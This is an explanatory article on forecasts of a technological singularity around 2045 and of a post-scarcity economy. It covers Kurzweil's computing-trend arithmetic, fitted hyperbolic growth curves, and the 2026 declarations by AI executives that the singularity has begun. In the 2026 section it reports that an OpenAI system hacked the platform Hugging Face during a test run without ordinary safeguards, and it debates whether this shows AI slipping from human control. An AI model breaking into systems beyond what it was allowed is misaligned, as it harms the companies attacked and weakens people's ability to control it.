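# Forecasts of a technological singularity in the 2040s and the expectation of a post-scarcity economy

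## What is meant by a singularity and by post-scarcity

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological progress becomes so fast that human affairs change beyond prediction or control. Most writers who expect one think artificial intelligence (AI) will cause it, and the best-known predicted date, 2045, comes from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. Many of the same people expect machines to make goods so plentiful that another system replaces capitalism, a condition they call post-scarcity. The two expectations need separate treatment because runaway growth could leave most people poor, and an economy could meet everyone's basic needs without a singularity.

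### Four senses of one word

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, for instance by going to infinity. The Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann seems to have been the first to apply the word to technology. The evidence is a recollection by his colleague Stanislaw Ulam, who wrote in 1958 that the two had discussed how technology kept speeding up, as if humanity were nearing "some essential singularity" after which life could not go on as before. Ulam's sentence concerns acceleration in general and does not mention thinking machines.

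The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His argument makes it plausible that improvement would continue, but not that it would speed up. That depends on how much each machine gains over the last and on the generation time, which is the time from one system to the successor it helps to build. If improvements become harder to find faster than the designers become better at finding them, progress slows and no explosion follows.

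Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction author, adopted Good's loop but emphasized what people can foresee. In his 1993 essay, he wrote that people will have to throw out their existing models at that point, because "a new reality rules". Once minds greater than ours steer events, people cannot forecast what those minds will do, much as a novelist cannot write a convincing character far cleverer than the novelist.

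Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) popularised a friendlier version of the singularity than Good's. Kurzweil expects human and machine intelligence to merge around 2045, rather than machines leaving people behind. He gets the date by extending trends in computing.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in 2007 that these definitions conflict, although readers tend to take them as supporting each other. Kurzweil, for example, expects human-level AI in 2029 and then extends his curves another sixteen years, to 2045. On Good's account, the curves should bend sharply upward soon after 2029, because machines will have started to do the designing, while Vinge's account implies that nobody can draw them past that point. A person can still consistently forecast when superhuman AI will arrive and decline to forecast what comes next, as Vinge did. But evidence for smooth trends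 in computing is not evidence for an intelligence explosion, and an argument that the future is unpredictable cannot support a detailed picture of life in 2045.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most or all cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field. Both terms describe a level of ability rather than a process like Good's intelligence explosion, and AGI could in principle arrive without starting such an explosion.

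### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every ten years, which is growth of about 7% a year, reaches 2 in year 10, 4 in year 20, 8 in year 30 and 16 in year 40. It eventually becomes enormous but is finite at every date. No point on the curve is special, because the percentage growth rate is the same in year 40 as in year 0.

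Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with size, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If the same quantity takes ten years to double, then five, then two and a half, and so on, it reaches 2 in year 10, 4 in year 15, 8 in year 17.5 and 16 in year 18.75. The infinitely many doubling times add up to twenty years, so the curve goes to infinity in year 20. Good's loop would produce this series if each machine were twice as able as its maker and took half as long to build its successor. If each generation took the same time, the loop would produce the exponential series instead.

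Year 20 in this example is a mathematical singularity, a finite date at which a quantity in a model becomes infinite. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the model must fail before then. Something the equation leaves out, such as energy, materials or the time experiments take, will slow the growth. A fitted curve with such a date may still be good evidence of acceleration, but it cannot show that anything in particular will happen on that date.

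Economists who study advanced AI usually use a less extreme threshold, calling growth explosive when world output rises by 30% a year or more. Output would then double in under three years, compared with more than twenty at the roughly 3% growth of recent decades. Growth at a steady 30% is still exponential, so output would remain finite at any date.

### Post-scarcity and capitalism

Post-scarcity is a state in which goods are plentiful and take little human labour to produce. The weak sense of the term covers basic needs such as food, housing and medicine, while the strong sense covers nearly all goods. The distinction matters because an economy that is post-scarcity in the weak sense can still have shops, prices and rich people.

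Post-scarcity in the strong sense cannot extend to positional goods, which people value for being better or rarer than what others have. No technology can give everyone the best view in the city. Falling marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, also doesn't remove every expense. The first copy of a program may have cost millions even if an extra copy costs almost nothing.

When only some things become cheap, the others can take up a larger share of spending. Suppose a household spends half its budget of 100 on manufactured goods and half on care for an elderly parent. If the price of goods falls by 90%, the household can buy twice as many for 10 and spend the remaining 90 on care, raising care's share of the budget from 50% to 90%. This is the Baumol effect, in which a rising share of spending goes to activities whose productivity grows slowly, because everything else becomes cheap.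 How far cheap goods can make up for scarce care depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input or task can replace another. When it is below 1, the scarce input or task limits output, however abundant the other becomes.

Capitalism here means an economy in which private owners hold most productive assets, most people live by selling their labour, and firms produce for profit in markets. Writers who argue that abundance will end capitalism focus on different features. Some think that near-zero marginal cost will destroy profit, some expect automation to end wage labour, and some want the public to own the machines. One feature can disappear while the others remain. If machines did all the work and a few firms owned them, wage labour would disappear but private property and profit would remain, and the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners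 of assets rather than to workers, would approach 100%. Whether that would be the end of capitalism is partly a matter of definition, but hardly anyone who hopes for post-scarcity has that outcome in mind.

### Dated forecasts

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. J. Good | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine (more probable than not) | Before 2000 |
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 |
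| Hans Moravec | 1998 | Human-level AI | By 2040 |
| Hans Moravec | 1998 | Intelligence far beyond human | By 2050 |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI | 2029 |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2005 | Singularity | 2045 |

The rows give dates for different events, so they do not corroborate one another. Good's date has passed, and Vinge's range ends in 2030. Moravec, a roboticist, wrote in 1988 that computers powerful enough for human-level AI would exist before 2010; ten years later he expected human-level AI itself by 2040. Kurzweil reaffirmed both his dates in 2024. Good, Vinge and Kurzweil all put their outer limit 35 to 40 years after the time of writing, which is a little suspicious, but a handful of famous forecasts is too small and too selective a sample to show that forecasters habitually do this.

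### The declarations of 2026

During 2026 several people who run AI companies began to speak of the singularity in the present tense. Shivam's *AI singularity explained*, in the Indian newspaper *Business Standard*, sets out the sequence. On 20 May Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity". He called current progress in AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own, a dress rehearsal. On 22 July Elon Musk posted "We are in the Singularity". Three days later Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) notes that he spoke days after OpenAI's technology had hacked another company, the AI platform Hugging Face.

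Hassabis's reference to foothills implies that the singularity is still ahead, but neither he nor Musk defined the term. Altman's usage is the closest to Good's. In an essay of June 2025 he described a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", the current name for Good's loop, but said explicitly that this was not the same as an AI system updating its own code autonomously. In July 2026 he also said that the transition was part of "one crazy exponential" with no decisive tipping point. This is hard to reconcile with announcing that the singularity has arrived, since an exponential curve has no point that marks an arrival.

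The founders of the payments company Stripe dated the start of the singularity to January 1. According to The Free Press Journal's *Stripe Tells Investors The Singularity Began On January 1*, they conceded in an August letter that the term is vague, but justified the date by a break in long-term trends, including a sharp rise in the creation of new firms. This usage is closer to von Neumann's general acceleration than to ideas about machine intelligence, and the creation of new firms can increase for many reasons.

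Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave the most careful version on 17 October, in a lecture at the meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank in Bangkok. He quoted Vinge, said that the singularity had begun, and included a scenario of very fast American growth. In *Import AI 480*, a later issue of his newsletter, he defined the singularity as the period when scientific and technological progress outruns "the rate at which we humans can parse out and make sense of it". *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (Report, 2026), a version of a Reuters story, defined it as AI development outpacing human control, which is a different and more alarming claim. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026), a feature for *Fortune*, attributed a definition close to Clark's to Silicon Valley's leaders generally,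 describing the singularity as a turning point at which AI drives change faster than people can keep up.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 19th-century conjecture, together with the company's model Claude. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* described the claim as unverified. Two days later, Musk wrote, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity", as quoted in El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). He did not say which model he meant. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said instead that superintelligence "is arriving" and that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves.

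By Good's definition, the declarations look premature. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said he doesn't believe the threshold has been met and doesn't think Altman does either. Shivam reports that Russell pointed to Altman's expectation that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. The philosopher Nick Bostrom saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, and added that people living through such a transition might be unable to tell when they had crossed over.

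Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter made a more technical objection in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They point out that a language model's parameters are fixed once training ends, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from the break-in. But Good did not require a machine to rewrite itself while running, only to design another machine, and this can happen repeatedly through ordinary training runs. Riemer and Peter's stronger point is that people still start and direct every round of this process.

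In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus considered each meaning of "singularity" separately. He listed ten tasks that an AI as good as the best humans should manage, taken from an earlier bet of his, and counted at most two that current systems can do. On loss of control, he argued that people can still switch the systems off, and that a human at OpenAI had launched the Hugging Face test without ordinary safeguards. James Barrat, who writes on AI risk, took the same incident as evidence that AI had already "slipped from our control". Marcus has the stronger argument, because failing to contain one test is a serious problem for a company but does not show that nobody can stop the technology.

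Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied to Musk in November that AI still cannot drive a car in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in about 20 hours. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) also reported the retorts that the teenager has had 17 years of training and that driverless cars already take paying passengers. LeCun's example is an objection to claims of superintelligence in every domain, but a weaker objection to Good, who referred to intellectual activities and singled out the design of machines.

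Clark's sense is harder to refute, mainly because it requires less. His example is a startup that ran an unreleased Anthropic model and, on the third day of the run, reported a proof of a quantum computing conjecture that had been open since 2008. A proof-checking program accepted the proof, and people must now work out what it means. But no scientist could keep up with all of science before AI either, so the definition needs to specify how much the gap has widened. Another of Clark's examples is evidence both for and against his claim. On a set of 50 unpublished physics problems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished with 49 correct after it rejected several of the official answers as wrong. The physicists rechecked their calculations and found the errors, so they could still follow the argument once the model had produced it.

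None of these speakers claimed that people have merged with machines, so Kurzweil's singularity, the one dated to 2045, remains a forecast even for those who say the singularity has begun.

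## Computing trends and the date 2045

Kurzweil bases his date for the singularity on the price of computing. He estimates how many calculations a human brain performs, extends the long-run trend in how much computing $1,000 buys, and picks the year in which new machines outperform all human brains combined by a huge margin. The trend gives 2045 only with this threshold, which Kurzweil chose himself, and the date depends much more on the growth rate than on his assumptions about the brain.

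### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001) argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that technology progresses the way evolution does, with each stage supplying better tools for making the next. Better computers, for example, help engineers design better computers, so computing power grows exponentially. As computing gets cheaper, people also spend more on it, and the percentage growth rate itself rises. Kurzweil calls the result double exponential growth, which is faster than exponential growth but slower than hyperbolic growth. The doubling time keeps shrinking, but the curve is finite at every date and so has no mathematical singularity.

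The essay includes a small model of this. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the stock of knowledge about building computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Together these give dW/dt = cW, which is ordinary exponential growth. He then lets total spending on computation, N, grow exponentially, so that dW/dt = cNW. The percentage growth rate of knowledge is now cN, which itself rises exponentially. (The solution he prints has an exponent that grows only with the square of time, which is slower, but his assumptions do imply the double exponential.)

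The argument assumes, questionably, that a unit of computing adds as much knowledge late in the process as it did early on. As with Good's loop, growth can slow if improvements get harder to find. Economists have argued that improvements do get harder to find under Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

Kurzweil fitted his curve to 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. His formula for the calculations per second that $1,000 buys is 10^(6 × 3.4^x − 11), where x is the number of centuries since 1900. It gives about 2.5 billion in 2000, 10¹⁷ in 2026 and 10²⁶ in 2049.

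He also makes a broader claim, that the pace of technological progress as a whole doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes this claim alongside his expectation that want and disease will disappear. The total is about 20,000 years if each decade is counted entirely at the pace reached by its end, and about 15,000 if the pace doubles smoothly. Unlike calculations per dollar, which can be counted, technological progress as a whole has no unit of measurement.

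### The sum behind 2045

The calculation starts with an estimate of the human brain's computing power. Moravec estimated that matching the retina's detection of edges and movement takes about a billion instructions per second. The whole brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as this retinal tissue, so scaling up by weight gives roughly 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Similar scaling from simulations of hearing and of the cerebellum gave 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. Kurzweil used 10¹⁶ to be conservative. In the 2001 essay, he had calculated 2 × 10¹⁶ by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection.

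Ten billion people at 10¹⁶ each come to 10²⁶ calculations per second for all humanity. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a page by a project that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the remaining steps from the 2005 book:

| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second that $1,000 buys | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| Yearly spending on computation | $10¹² | $10¹² |
| Capacity built in one year | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
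| Multiple of all human brains | 1 | 1 billion |

A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, which explains the third row. Kurzweil says that matching humanity in the early 2030s won't yet be the singularity, because it won't have expanded human intelligence profoundly enough. He expects a billionfold surplus to do so, and therefore sets the date at 2045.

Nothing in the calculation explains why the surplus has to be a billion. AI Impacts suggests that the figure might make sense as an upper bound, a point by which something disruptive should already have happened, but finds it unclear why the events of the early 2030s would not be disruptive enough. AI Impacts also notes that Kurzweil counts the hardware built in a year when he means to compare totals. The difference is small because computers last only a few years.

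In a question-and-answer text for *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil explains the delay by calling the merger of people and machines "just the precursor". He says the singularity comes when machine intelligence redesigns itself so quickly that unenhanced people cannot follow. This explains the order of the two events but not a gap of a dozen years or more, because his calculation does not include the speed of redesign.

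The table's two columns are also hard to reconcile. They differ by a factor of a billion, or about thirty doublings, so each doubling would have to take five months. By the book's own notes, a gain that large takes about 21 years. The figures become consistent if the first column starts from Kurzweil's higher estimate for specialised chips and borrowed idle machines, 10²⁰ calculations per second for $1,000. But then the machines built in a single year of the early 2030s would already exceed humanity's computing capacity a thousandfold, and Kurzweil would still not call that a singularity.

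In the 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil still bases the 2045 date on long-term trends, and calls the word "singularity" a metaphor for people's inability to comprehend so radical a shift. He says a machine should match one person by 2029, and merged human and machine intelligence should far exceed today's level by 2045. In a 2024 interview with *The Guardian*, he described the expansion by 2045 as a millionfold. That may not be the same quantity as the billionfold surplus in his 2005 forecast, which compared one year's new machines with all human brains. But if it is a lower threshold, his reasoning implies a date earlier than 2045, which he has not changed.

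### How far the inputs move the date

Kurzweil's best defence of the calculation is that, under exponential growth, large errors move the date by relatively few years. If his estimate of the brain's computing capacity is a thousand times too low, ten more doublings make up the difference. That takes ten years at one doubling a year, or eight once he allows for the doubling time getting shorter. An error of the same size in yearly spending or in the threshold would move the date by the same amount, because these quantities are multiplied together.

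This defence depends on the growth rate. The right-hand column below shows the same calculation at 49% a year, the recent pace for AI chips.

| Error to make up | Delay by Kurzweil's reckoning | Delay at 49% growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| A thousandfold | 8 years | 17 years |
| A millionfold | 15 years | 35 years |
| A billionfold | 21 years | 52 years |

The table can also be used to estimate how much earlier the singularity would arrive under a lower threshold. Kurzweil requires machines to have a billion times humanity's capacity. Someone who thinks a thousand times is enough should expect the singularity about fifteen years before he does. This change in threshold shifts the date about as much as a millionfold error in the neuroscience would.

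### Measured prices up to 2026

Epoch AI (2026), a research institute that tracks AI, found that the performance bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023, after inflation. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 21 months. Under Kurzweil's 2001 formula, the doubling time would fall below eleven months by 2026.

Epoch AI compared Nvidia's GB300 with the P100, launched in 2016. The newer chip costs about 5.5 times as much and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. Over this longer period of nine years, that is again close to 49% a year. Kurzweil's formula gives an almost 800-fold increase over the same period.

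Computing power per dollar is also below Kurzweil's curve. The best value Epoch AI reports is Google's TPU v6e chip, at 3.6 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar, or 3.6 × 10¹⁵ for $1,000. (This unit multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each, so that chips don't rate higher just for using less precise arithmetic.) Even if every bit-operation counts as a full calculation, which is very generous, $1,000 buys about a third of the 10¹⁶ calculations per second that Kurzweil assigns to one brain, and about a thirtieth of what his formula gives for 2026. With eight bits to a calculation, the shortfall against the formula is about 240-fold. Adjusting for inflation since 2001 narrows these gaps by less than a factor of two. If computing power per dollar keeps growing at 49% a year, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second around 2086, even when each bit-operation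 counts as a full calculation.

Total capacity has grown much faster than capacity per dollar. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026), the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. At that pace, a billionfold gain would take about 23 years, close to Kurzweil's 21. But if performance per dollar rises by 49% a year, spending must be rising by nearly 70% a year to account for the rest. At that rate, spending would grow well over a hundredfold in a decade, which the world could not afford unless AI also raised incomes enormously. The computing used to train the largest models has grown even faster. Epoch estimated in 2024 that it had increased four to five times a year since 2010, and much of that growth also came from larger budgets. Kurzweil's 2001 model includes rising spending, but his calculation for 2045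 holds it at a trillion dollars a year.

These hardware totals are not enough to predict when the singularity will come. Epoch AI puts the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the site has the capacity of about 150,000 brains by Kurzweil's estimate. Supercomputers reached the capacity of one brain in 2011, as he had forecast, when Japan's K computer performed 10¹⁶ operations per second, but the K computer did not have human-level intelligence. Kurzweil has always said that hardware is necessary but not sufficient.

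### S-curves and knees

Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts the growth of technologies, argued in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that Kurzweil mistakes logistic curves for exponentials. A logistic curve, or S-curve, starts like an exponential and then levels off at a ceiling. The two are hard to tell apart early. If the ceiling is 1,000, the logistic curve is at about 91 when the exponential reaches 100, a difference that noisy data would hide. When the exponential reaches 1,000, the logistic curve is at 500, and when the exponential reaches 10,000, it is at about 909.

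Kurzweil had addressed this objection in 2001. He agreed that each technology, including the silicon chip, follows an S-curve, but he expected a new technology to take over whenever an old one levels off. Computing had already passed from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes, would speed up progress.

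Later events support both Kurzweil and Modis in part. Price-performance kept growing exponentially after 2019, so the ceiling that Modis expected has not appeared in these data. But nanotube computers did not replace silicon. Engineers kept improving silicon, mainly through chips designed for the arithmetic that AI uses, and growth has been slower than Kurzweil's formula requires. The four past shifts from one computing technology to the next are some evidence that another will follow, but only weak evidence that each will arrive on time and be faster than the last.

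The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected in 2006 to Kurzweil's talk of a "knee", the place where an exponential curve turns sharply upward. Since no point on an exponential curve is special, changing the chart's vertical scale moves the apparent knee.

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil concedes that there is no mathematical discontinuity and that growth rates stay finite. He writes that the break will only appear abrupt from a human point of view. He illustrates this with the old story of the inventor who asks an emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of a chessboard and double the amount on each square after it. Halfway across the board, the emperor owes about one large field of rice, and by the end he owes more than the Earth could grow. This is a fair account of why people notice exponential growth late, but it makes the knee in the curve depend on the observer. To date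 the knee, Kurzweil would have to say how much change people can absorb. Hofstadter said in 2023 that language models had badly shaken his belief that human-level AI was remote, but this does not affect his point about curves.

### The milestone chart

Kurzweil's other famous chart plots milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, the vertical axis shows the time until the next event, and both axes are logarithmic. The points fall close to a straight line, which he interprets as continual acceleration, first in biology and then in technology.

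Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, pointed out in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006) that such a chart always leads to the date on which it is drawn. If a list contains events from a million, 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago, each gap is a tenth of the one before, and the gaps shrink towards zero at the present. Someone in 1900 who remembered recent events in more detail than distant ones would have drawn the same straight line, leading to 1900.

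The biologist P. Z. Myers added that the choice of early events is arbitrary, since the history of life offers thousands of candidates and Kurzweil's selection leads neatly to humans. Kurzweil responds with a second chart, which combines fifteen lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan and shows the same line. This reasonably answers the charge that he picked events to suit himself, but not Kelly's objection, because the compilers of all fifteen lists lived in the same century and would share its bias towards recent events. Kurzweil can point out that his date comes from the price of computing, but in that case the chart does not support the 2045 date.

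Modis distilled the fifteen lists into the 28 clusters of events that Kurzweil printed in his book, but he rejects the conclusion. In 2021, he argued that an exponential trend would have produced five more milestones in the previous twenty years, each comparable to the transistor, nuclear energy, the discovery of DNA's structure or the internet, and that he could see none. A defender of the trend could propose smartphones, gene editing or the language models that became widely known a year later, but reaching five would require a generous standard. The need to argue over each candidate supports Myers's complaint that the chart has no rule for what counts as a milestone.

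Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at the US Naval Air Warfare Center, claimed that innovation was slowing down. In *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), he compared a list of about 7,000 innovations with world population and found that the rate of innovation per person peaked in 1873. American patents per person peaked in 1915. Kurzweil replied that Huebner's list was arbitrary and had no basis as a measure of innovation. Myers makes the same criticism of the milestone chart.

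A better reply is that the pace of change depends on the total number of innovations, not the number per person. World population more than quadrupled between 1873 and 2005, so innovations per person could fall by half while the total doubled. American patents per person have also risen well above their 1915 level since the 1990s, although foreign applicants now receive about half of them and changes in patent law affect the count. Huebner's figures are more troubling as possible evidence that each inventor achieves less than before. That would undermine the assumption in Kurzweil's model that computing adds knowledge at an undiminished rate.

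### Allen's complexity brake

The most substantial criticism concerns software. In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, published in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that faster hardware would not produce human-level AI without a scientific understanding of how human cognition works. They argued that a "complexity brake" slows progress towards that understanding, because researchers need more specialised knowledge and more elaborate theories the deeper they go into a natural system. Each structure in the brain evolved for its own purpose, so learning how one works helps only a little with the next. In their experience, software did not improve exponentially either. They expected people to still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

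Kurzweil replied in the same magazine within days. On software, he cited a benchmark problem in production planning that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about one minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 in that 43-millionfold gain, and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000. He also argued that the brain's design cannot be as intricate as Allen supposed, because the genome that specifies it holds only about 50 million bytes after compression. He concluded that the brain must repeat a modest number of patterns many times.

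The genome argument is the weaker half. Myers criticized an earlier version in 2010, arguing that an engineer can't read a genome like a blueprint because what it produces depends on how proteins fold and interact, and on how cells respond to one another as the embryo grows. Even a short genome can produce a result that is very hard to work out from the genome alone.

The software argument has held up better, although a single well-chosen problem proves little. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected prices for running AI benchmarks and found that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen by a factor of five to ten each year. Chips improve by only about 50% a year, so something other than hardware accounts for most of the fall, and better algorithms are an obvious candidate. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that software does not improve exponentially.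 However, Gundlach and colleagues also note that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has required more expensive models, which is roughly what a complexity brake would look like.

Kurzweil and Allen both assumed that human-level AI would depend on neuroscience. Kurzweil expected researchers to have effective software models of the brain by the mid-2020s, and Allen thought they would take far longer. Researchers instead built today's language models by training large networks on text, without first reverse-engineering the brain. Allen was probably right about how long brain models would take, but they mattered less to AI than he thought. Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level AI looks far more plausible than it did in 2011, largely for reasons he did not give.

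### Kurzweil's record as a forecaster

Kurzweil often cites his past accuracy as a reason to trust the law of accelerating returns. In 2010, he reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He rated 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong, and reported an overall accuracy of 86%.

Independent scorers were much less generous. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, split the same book's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to judge them. They rated only about two in five as true or weakly true. Armstrong still thought this respectable for such detailed forecasts made ten years ahead. In 2020, he repeated the exercise with 105 of the book's statements about 2019. Volunteers rated about a quarter as true or weakly true, and more than half as plainly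 false.

The gap between 86% and about 40% comes partly from how each side divided the text into predictions and partly from how charitably each read it. Some forecasts were wrong even on a charitable reading. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 "computers will disappear", with eyeglasses and contact lenses projecting images directly onto people's retinas. Engineers have since built versions of such displays, but most people in 2026 still look at a screen. Many of his other misses also placed a real technology ten or twenty years too early. His forecasts have been most accurate about the raw capacity of the largest computers and less accurate about when people would adopt the technologies that capacity made possible.

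His accuracy also fell as the horizon lengthened, from about 40% at ten years to about 25% at twenty, and he first predicted the 2045 date forty years in advance. His 2029 forecast will be tested more formally than the others, because in 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass a demanding version of the Turing test by the end of 2029. In this test, judges try to tell a machine from people by conversation alone.

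## Long-run growth and fitted dates

A second argument for a mid-century singularity is based on long-run growth rather than data on computers. Several researchers have fitted curves to centuries or millennia of world population or output, found that growth sped up as these increased, and calculated when the fitted curve goes to infinity. Their dates range from 2022 to well into the 22nd century. The earliest have already passed, and two of the best-known fall around 2050.

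### The time left on a hyperbola

Most of these curves come from one equation. Let A be the size of whatever is growing, such as world output, and suppose that

dA/dt = kA^r

where k and r are constants. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, g = kA^(r−1). Growth is exponential if r is 1 and hyperbolic if r is above 1. With an r of 2, for example, doubling A doubles the growth rate.

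To find out when A becomes infinite, rearrange the equation as A^(−r) dA = k dt and integrate both sides from the present to the singularity. The left side comes to A₀^(1−r)/(r−1), where A₀ is the present size, and the right side comes to kT, where T is the time left. The present growth rate g is kA₀^(r−1), so this simplifies to

T = 1/(g(r−1))

The result is very sensitive to r, as the figures for present growth of 3% a year show.

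| r | Years left | Date, counting from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.75 | 19 | 2045 |
| 2 | 33 | 2059 |
| 1.55 | 61 | 2087 |
| 1.1 | 333 | 2359 |

An r of 2.75 would give Kurzweil's date, but none of the studies below finds a value that high for total world output. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of the equation with random timing. It shows that if r might be arbitrarily close to 1, the average wait for a singularity is infinite, even for someone certain that r is above 1.

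The formula also assumes that growth keeps rising along the curve. For the 2045 date to hold, growth would have to exceed 6% a year by 2036. If growth is still 3% in 2036, the formula will again give a date 19 years away, in 2055.

### The doomsday equation

In *Doomsday*, a 1960 article in *Science*, Heinz von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted the equation to world population. They reasoned that exponential growth suits creatures that multiply independently of one another, but people copy each other's innovations, so a larger population can grow faster. The mathematician Brad Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that they used 24 population estimates, from the year 0 to 1958, and found an r of about 2. Their curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, von Foerster's 115th birthday. Two dozen rough estimates cannot support a date that precise. The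 forecast also depended on population continuing to grow as it had over the previous two thousand years.

With an r of 2, population doubles each time the time left before doomsday halves. From 2.7 billion in 1960, the curve doubles to roughly 5.5 billion by 1994, and Willms found that the real population that year was slightly above the curve. But the next doubling takes only sixteen years, to nearly 11 billion in 2010, when about 7 billion people were alive. On the predicted doomsday there were a little over 8 billion. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.*, a 1960 report on the paper, presented von Foerster as the latest person to predict human extinction. The first fitted date was therefore a warning about overcrowding and had nothing to do with abundance.

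The economist Michael Kremer gave a fuller mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He assumed that for most of history people lived near subsistence, so better technology soon raised population instead of incomes, and population grew in step with technology. He also assumed that more people have more ideas, which everyone can use, so technology's growth rate is proportional to population. Together, these assumptions make population's growth rate proportional to its size, which is the equation with an r of 2.

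Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years, relating growth in each period to the population at its start. He found an r of 2.22 with data up to 1960, and 2.03 in another version of the regression. He also compared regions long isolated from one another. Technology advanced furthest in Eurasia and Africa, which had the most people, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. This comparison supports the mechanism without relying on ancient growth rates, although it covers only four regions, which also differ in other ways. Kremer was explaining past growth and did not give a date for a singularity.

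### Growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) accounted for the same acceleration without a hyperbola. Hanson took a series of world output compiled by Brad De Long, replaced the estimates for before 10,000 BC with newer ones going back two million years, and fitted a combination of exponentials. He interpreted these as three modes of growth: hunting, with a doubling time of 224,000 years; farming, with one of 909 years; and industry, with one of 6.3 years. World output does not yet double every 6.3 years because, in Hanson's fit, the present economy is still a mixture of farming and industry.

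Farming economies grew about 250 times as fast as hunting economies, and industrial economies about 140 times as fast as farming ones. Another jump of similar size would produce an economy that doubles every nine to sixteen days. Hanson concluded that, going by the data alone, people should expect very large changes within a century.

Two past jumps are a tiny sample, and they give much less evidence about when a third would start than about how large it might be. Hanson's earlier paper, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), used a different model, in which growth stays slow as long as people's impatience limits how much they invest. In that model, the switch to fast growth comes around 2150.

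### A date of 2052

In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001), Johansen and Sornette used methods from the physics of cracking materials, which Sornette had also applied to stock market crashes. They analyzed United Nations population estimates from the year 0 to 1998, De Long's figures for world output, and stock indexes, including the Dow Jones back to 1790.

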